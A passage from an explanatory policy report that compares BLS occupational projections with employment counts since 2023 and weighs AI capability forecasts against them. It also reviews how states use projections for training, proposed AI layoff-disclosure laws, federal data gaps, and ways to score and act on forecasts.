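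BLS converts each source's scores into percentile ranks, so that an occupation ranked 0.90 scores higher than 90 percent of the others. It then takes one median for the three sources that estimate what AI could do and another for the two that record what people use it for. An occupation ranked 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 in the first three and 0.80 and 0.60 in the other two has medians of 0.90 and 0.70. BLS uses an algorithm to sort occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four groups. For 211 of the 4,155 ranks, the source did not cover the occupation, so BLS estimated the rank from the other sources and the occupation's major group.

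TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the top category. They include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall by 5.3 percent, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow by 3.8 percent. Both projections are consistent with a top rating because AI may help a web developer finish more sites for a growing number of customers, or let a call centre answer the same number of calls with fewer people, and the categories do not distinguish between these effects. BLS warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, wages, productivity or adoption, and that a low rating does not mean a job is safe.

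Because the categories are based on ranks, they also cannot show whether AI is becoming more capable. If the share of work AI could do doubled in every occupation, each would keep its rank and category. The three theoretical sources describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five sources leave out image and video generation, which matters for graphic designers and film editors.

The five sources are not independent of one another either. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied Eloundou and colleagues' method, and Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as one that AI could speed up. An error in those ratings could therefore affect three of the five sources.

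Anthropic's researchers found that BLS projects slower growth to 2034 for occupations with more exposure to AI, CBS News reported. A similar overlap weakens this finding. BLS analysts had used Eloundou and colleagues' scores to choose which occupations to study for AI effects, so some agreement between the projections and the researchers' exposure measure was to be expected.

### Counts since 2023

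The 2023–33 projections have eight years left to run, but BLS has counted employment twice since it made them. The table compares its 2025 counts with the 2023 starting point, in thousands of jobs.

| Occupation | 2023 | Projected, 2033 | 2025 | Change, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,955 | 2,806 | 2,666 | −9.8% |
| Credit analysts | 74 | 71 | 65 | −12.2% |
| Database administrators | 81 | 87 | 75 | −6.8% |
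| Personal financial advisers | 321 | 376 | 299 | −6.7% |
| Software developers | 1,692 | 1,996 | 1,718 | +1.5% |
| Claims adjusters | 345 | 330 | 376 | +9.0% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 366 | 371 | 405 | +10.6% |
| Data scientists | about 203 | about 276 | 276 | +36% |
| All occupations | 167,850 | 174,589 | 170,300 | +1.5% |

Customer service jobs have fallen much faster than BLS projected. The agency expected a loss of 149,000 over ten years, but the occupation lost 289,000 in two. A year after making that projection, BLS projected that the number of jobs would fall from 2,814,000 in 2024 to 2,660,000 in 2034, but it had already reached 2,666,000 in 2025. BLS now projects a loss of 142,000 by 2035, slightly less than the 148,000 lost between 2024 and 2025.

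AI may not have caused most of this. Older automated phone systems, self-service websites and call centres abroad also reduce the need for American staff. But whatever the cause, BLS again projected a much smaller decline than the one that followed.

BLS expected AI to reduce the number of claims adjusters and nearly stop the growth of paralegals, but employment in both occupations grew much faster than in the economy as a whole. BLS still lowered its projection for each occupation in both later rounds. The projections could still prove right by 2035, because insurers and law firms may not yet use AI for enough of the work to need fewer people. Employment of software developers grew only as fast as total employment, although the original projection implied about twice that pace.

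Machovec and colleagues' tables cover 17 individual occupations. By 2025, employment had moved in the projected direction in nine of them, about what chance would produce. In four of the 17, including paralegals and credit analysts, employment had already gone past the level projected for 2033. Two years is too short to judge a ten-year projection, but BLS advises readers to rely on the direction and relative size of its projected changes rather than the exact numbers, and so far the direction has been unreliable for these occupations.

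Some of the movement is noise. The BLS estimate of the number of technical writers rose from 50,100 in 2023 to 56,400 in 2024, then fell to 46,400 in 2025. Employers probably did not hire and then dismiss that many people. Small samples and changes in how employers describe jobs could produce such swings. Noise is a much weaker explanation for the decline in customer service, a very large occupation that lost a similar number of jobs in each of the two years.

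These totals don't show the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data between young workers in exposed occupations and their less exposed peers. The gap was 16 percent in the October 2025 version of their study, according to Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI's Impact on Labor Markets*, and 19 percent in the 2026 version. BLS doesn't break down its projections by age, so a projection could be exactly right for an occupation in which employers had almost stopped hiring beginners.

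The Banque de France, the French central bank, reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Canadian study gives reason for caution. The study, by Statistics Canada and reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A generally weak market for young workers could explain that fall, and may explain some of the fall in other countries. The American and French results are harder to explain this way because they compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

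### A forecast with the opposite assumption

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

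The AI Futures Project's forecast conflicts most sharply with BLS's projections for computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to AI research. BLS projects that their number will grow from 38,600 in 2025 to 47,000 in 2035, partly because it expects firms to need them to develop AI. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will be able to do the work of the best of these scientists about eight years before the projection period ends.

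The two forecasts differ mainly on whether the past pace of technical change is a guide to the future. BLS assumes it is, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up the research that produces better AI, which would make progress accelerate. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This evidence is directly relevant, but it is a single estimate, and research at other firms or the later stages of development may not speed up as much. The group also changed its view quickly. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Unlike the AI Futures Project, BLS has a long record of errors that users can study.

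The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, while BLS forecasts how many people employers will hire, so both could be right for a few years. For example, AI could outperform most civil engineers while regulations still required an engineer to sign the drawings. BLS's argument that firms adopt technology slowly therefore remains relevant even if AI improves very fast. But the argument weakens as AI takes on more of an occupation's work, because employers then have more to gain from reorganising, and AI could help them do it.

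The two forecasts also differ in that BLS assumes full employment. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies nothing definite about total employment, but if it is right, BLS's assumption is much less likely to hold.

Annual updates help BLS only if the change is slow enough to appear in its data. BLS will publish the 2026–36 projections in 2027, starting from employment in 2026. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the 2026 employment counts will not reflect its effects.

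## Using surveys and projections in AI policy

State governments use BLS projections to help decide which training courses to pay for. Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, state and local boards use labour market projections to draw up lists of in-demand occupations. The law's main grants normally pay only for training that leads to a listed occupation. State analysts make their own projections, but build them partly from the national ones.

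### From national projections to state training lists

Cunningham (2026), in *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, explains that the state's analysts take the changes BLS makes to each occupation's share of an industry's jobs and apply them to Oregon's industries. They also adopt BLS's assumption that technology displaces workers gradually. Where AI has not yet affected employment, they may use their own judgement, usually conservatively. BLS also adjusts conservatively, so the Oregon figures may be doubly cautious.

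| Projected change, 2024–34 | United States | Oregon | Oregon, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.1% | +6.4% | +140,393 |
| Software developers | +15.8% | +14.1% | +3,011 |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −1.3% | −2,912 |
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% | −5.7% | −1,325 |
| Claims adjusters | −5.1% | −7.2% | −204 |
| Radiologists | +2.7% | +10.4% | +17 |

The state and national figures differ mainly because Oregon's industries are growing at different rates from the nation's. Any error in a national judgement about AI still affects the projections for Oregon and every other state that uses the same adjustments. If customer service employment in Oregon fell at the national pace between 2024 and 2025, the state lost about 1,200 of these jobs in one year, almost as many as it had projected losing over ten years.

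State figures also lag behind national revisions. BLS has since cut its projected growth for software developers to 10.2 percent, but a student who reads the Oregon table will see 14.1 percent until the state's next annual update.

### What an error costs a student

A hypothetical example shows how wrong a projection can be before a training decision based on it stops being worthwhile. An occupation has 10,000 workers, and 600 leave each year. The state projects that it will have 11,000 jobs in ten years. That means 100 new jobs and 700 total openings a year, so the state pays for 700 places a year on a two-year course. The course costs each student $60,000 in fees and lost wages, and those who get a job in the occupation earn $12,000 a year more.

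| Actual jobs after ten years | Openings a year | Trainees who get one | Years to recover the average student's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 (as projected) | 700 | 100% | 5 |
| 9,800 (projection 12% too high) | 580 | 83% | 6 |
| 8,500 (projection 29% too high) | 450 | 64% | 8 |
| 5,000 (jobs halve) | 100 | 14% | 35 |

In BLS's 1984–95 round, the average error was 12 percent for large occupations and 29 percent for small ones. The projected direction is wrong in both of those rows, but the course still pays off for most students because most openings come from people leaving. The course fails only in the last row, where employment falls about as much as it did for typists between 1988 and 2000. BLS had correctly projected that typist employment would fall.

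A four-year degree costs more than a two-year course and leaves more time for the occupation to change. An occupation that kept shrinking as fast as customer service did between 2023 and 2025 would be 10 percent smaller after a two-year course and 19 percent smaller after a four-year degree. But a degree is easier to use in other occupations. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that, initially, employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

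Suppose a degree costs $160,000 in fees and lost wages and raises annual pay from $40,000 to $60,000. A graduate recovers the cost in eight years. If graduate pay is 13 percent lower, at $52,200, recovering the cost takes about 13 years. It would take less time if the 13 percent gap closed as graduates gained experience, but results for their first jobs cannot show whether it does.

Projections can therefore help policymakers choose between broad fields, such as health care and office work, and decide whether to keep funding a course for a large, stable occupation. They are a poor basis for setting the exact number of places on a course for a small occupation. They are no use for deciding when to expand unemployment benefits, because BLS assumes full employment. BLS also did not design the projections to capture the pace or timing of AI-driven change, according to *What can federal data collection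 tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech 2026), a review for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

### Requiring employers to report

Lawmakers have responded to these gaps mostly by trying to collect more data. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs introduced in Congress in the year to March 2026. The best known is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that companies would file every quarter and include hires as well as layoffs.

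The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, from Senator Jim Banks and three colleagues, would add a statement about AI to the notices that larger employers must already give before a mass layoff. It would also pay for new forecasts and add questions to federal surveys. Some states have moved faster, as Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

| Measure | What employers must report | Status in early December 2026 |
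|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Warner bill | Quarterly AI-related layoffs and hires | Sent to a Senate committee in November 2025; House version introduced in June 2026 |
| PREPARE bill | AI's share of a mass layoff | Introduced in December 2025; Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| New York layoff notices | A tick in a box if AI is a cause | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether AI is connected to a layoff | In force since October 2026 |
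| California SB 951 | Notice if AI is responsible for a mass layoff | Signed in September 2026; starts in July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs lost and gained through AI | Passed in June 2026; the governor has until the end of the year to decide |

The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

New York's experience suggests that a simple disclosure rule produces little information. In the first year of the new form, employers filed no notices that named AI. Between January and November 2026, roughly the same period, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributed 142,393 announced American job cuts to AI, 21 percent of the total. New York has about 6 percent of American jobs, so its proportionate share would be around 8,500. Many announced cuts never require a notice, but the gap is still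 large.

Employers may be overstating AI's role in announcements to please investors, or understating it on the form to avoid questions from a labour regulator. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs a human resources company, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Under the PREPARE bill, employers would have to estimate the percentage of a layoff that was due to AI, using guidance from the Department of Labor. A good-faith estimate would satisfy the law. A percentage is more informative than a ticked box, but the employer still has to guess how many people it would have employed without AI, so two honest companies could give very different estimates. GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Layoff notices also miss jobs that companies cut by leaving posts empty.

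Business groups object mainly to the burden of reporting. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* says the yearly reports would cover any business in the state with more than 50 employees and any publicly traded company. *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, from the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, says the bill could create the country's broadest requirement of this kind and that a veto is plausible. The first reports would be due in March 2027 (National Law Review, 2026), so companies would need to track AI's effects on their workforce before they knew whether the bill would become law.

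Central banks in Britain and Germany already collect similar information through voluntary surveys that ask executives how AI has changed their headcount. Executives who answer in confidence have less reason to distort their answers, but they still have to guess at AI's effect, and the surveys are too small to show which towns or occupations are losing jobs.

### Faster and more detailed data

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a federal hub to study AI's effect on workers. FedScoop (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Department of Labor still expected to unveil the hub in "the coming months". The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes a research lab that will combine public and private data.

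The private data will come partly from companies that sell AI. The Labor Department has signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Keith Sonderling, the acting labour secretary, said that "the government does not have the data" and promised to publish the findings. These companies can see what people use AI for, which no official survey measures well. But they see only their own customers, cannot see whether a customer later cuts jobs, and have a commercial interest in the results, so outside researchers will need the methods as well as the findings.

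Existing federal sources each miss something that an evaluator of AI forecasts would need, as Beech shows.

| Source | Delay | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey behind the unemployment rate | Monthly | Hard to narrow to single occupations; falling response rate |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | Misses people who do not or cannot claim |
| Survey of job openings | Monthly | No occupations; about 16,000 workplaces |
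| Linked wage records | 4 to 6 months | Industry but not occupation; no independent contractors |
| Survey of jobs and wages by occupation | Yearly, after about 6 months | No independent contractors |

Payroll companies' records avoid several of these gaps, since the companies process pay every month and often know each worker's age and job title. Researchers used these records to find that employment of young workers was weak in exposed occupations, which BLS's occupational totals do not show. But the records cover only the payroll company's clients. The company can also withdraw access at any time, so a government would be unwise to tie benefits to data it does not control.

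Adding job titles to the wage records that employers already file each quarter would cover far more workers. Beech reports that a growing number of states have done this or added similar details. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, recommended it at the July 2026 Senate hearing. She also urged agencies to link firms' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and wages. The Census Bureau could then compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that do not, without asking managers what caused changes in hiring or wages.

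Adding survey questions is the cheapest step and the easiest to get wrong. The Census Bureau has begun to ask workers how much time AI saves them, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. The PREPARE bill would extend such questions to five federal surveys and ask which type of AI people use, how often they use it and which tasks it affects. The bill would provide no extra money for this, although Axios describes response rates to BLS surveys as plummeting, and longer questionnaires tend to discourage replies. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, asked the senators for common definitions, which matter because the Census Bureau's change of wording in 2025 immediately raised measured AI use by more than half.

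### Ranges, scenarios and expert forecasts

Starting with its 1978–90 projections, BLS published high-growth and low-growth scenarios alongside its main projection. The *Handbook* used only the main one because BLS thought young people would struggle with the distinction between the three. BLS dropped the alternatives with the 1996–2006 round because, according to Rosenthal, few people used them and some treated the gap between them as a range of likely outcomes.

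That was a misreading, because the scenarios differed in their assumptions about the economy. A faster-growing economy has more typists and more nurses, but the scenarios did not test the effect of word processors spreading twice as fast as expected. Reviving them in the old form would therefore be of little use for studying AI. BLS would need to vary the speed of adoption and publish how each speed changes staffing patterns.

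The PREPARE bill would require true ranges. For at least 15 occupations, the Department of Labor would publish yearly forecasts for two, four and eight years ahead, normally running from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The outcome should then fall inside the range 60 percent of the time. The department would have to compare its results with a benchmark, such as an extended trend, and use a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they really believe. One such rule for a range from l to u, when the outcome x falls below it, is

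score = (u − l) + 5 × (l − x)

A lower score is better. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster had expected between 2,850,000 and 2,950,000 customer service jobs in 2025, and another had expected between 2,600,000 and 2,950,000. There were 2,666,000. In thousands of jobs, the first forecaster's score is the width of the range plus five times the distance by which it missed, or 100 + 5 × 184 = 1,020. The second forecaster's range included the outcome, so that score is just the width, 350. If there had been 2,900,000 jobs, the first forecaster would have scored better, with 100 against 350.

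This would correct several weaknesses in the present system, including its single-number projections and its lack of a trend benchmark. It would still take years to show whether the forecasters were any good. With 15 occupations, nine outcomes should fall inside the ranges, but even a well-calibrated forecaster could easily get six or twelve, and more extreme results are likely if one surprise about AI affects all 15 occupations. The duty to score the forecasts also ends ten years after the bill becomes law. If the department used all the time the bill allows, only the first round of eight-year forecasts could come due before then.

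The bill would also set up a forecasting prize open to the public. Recent evidence on outside forecasters is mixed. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, were about as far off as the public. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

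Todd scored forecasts of AI itself, not of employment. The New York executives who expected AI layoffs overestimated the effect on jobs and underestimated how fast their firms would adopt AI. Forecasters may therefore be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about employment. Prize questions on occupational employment would be more useful to a training agency than questions on AI test scores, though they would take longer to settle.

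### Acting on forecasts or on measured change

There is a good case for keeping BLS's conservative ten-year projections. BLS applies the same method to every occupation, updates the figures each year and publishes its errors, so users can learn how far to trust the projections. Acting on bolder forecasts is also risky. In 1988 BLS expected better equipment to reduce the number of hand packers by 12 percent, but the number rose by 60 percent. A state that had closed courses or moved packers into other work because of that projection would have wasted money. GovAI likewise warns that overreacting to AI could misallocate resources, while underpreparing could leave workers without support.

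Governments can rely less on forecasts by setting rules in advance that take effect when official data cross a threshold. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would raise the usual maximum duration of unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The extension would not depend on a forecast or on proof that AI caused the job losses.

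But 8.5 percent is a high threshold, which the national unemployment rate last reached in 2020. If AI eliminated half of the country's 2.67 million customer service jobs and none of those workers found another job, the rate would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points. If the threshold refers to the national rate, the bill would protect workers in a general slump but not if employment collapsed in only a few occupations, which is the kind of change BLS has most often underestimated.

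A rule for single occupations could use the projections as a baseline and the size of their error as a signal to act. BLS's 2023–33 projection implied about 2,940,000 customer service jobs in 2024 and 2,925,000 in 2025. The actual counts were 2,814,000 and 2,666,000, or 4 and 9 percent lower. If a state had agreed to offer retraining whenever an occupation fell 5 percent below its projected path, the 2025 count would have triggered the offer.

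Noise in the estimates would cause some false alarms. BLS's estimate for technical writers rose sharply after 2023, but by 2025 it was 7 percent below its 2023 level, which would also have triggered the offer if the state had expected no change. Requiring two low counts in a row would exclude technical writers and, with a 4 percent threshold, still catch customer service. But it would delay the offer, because the 2025 counts became available only in 2026, by which time anyone who had started a two-year customer service course in 2024 would have finished it.
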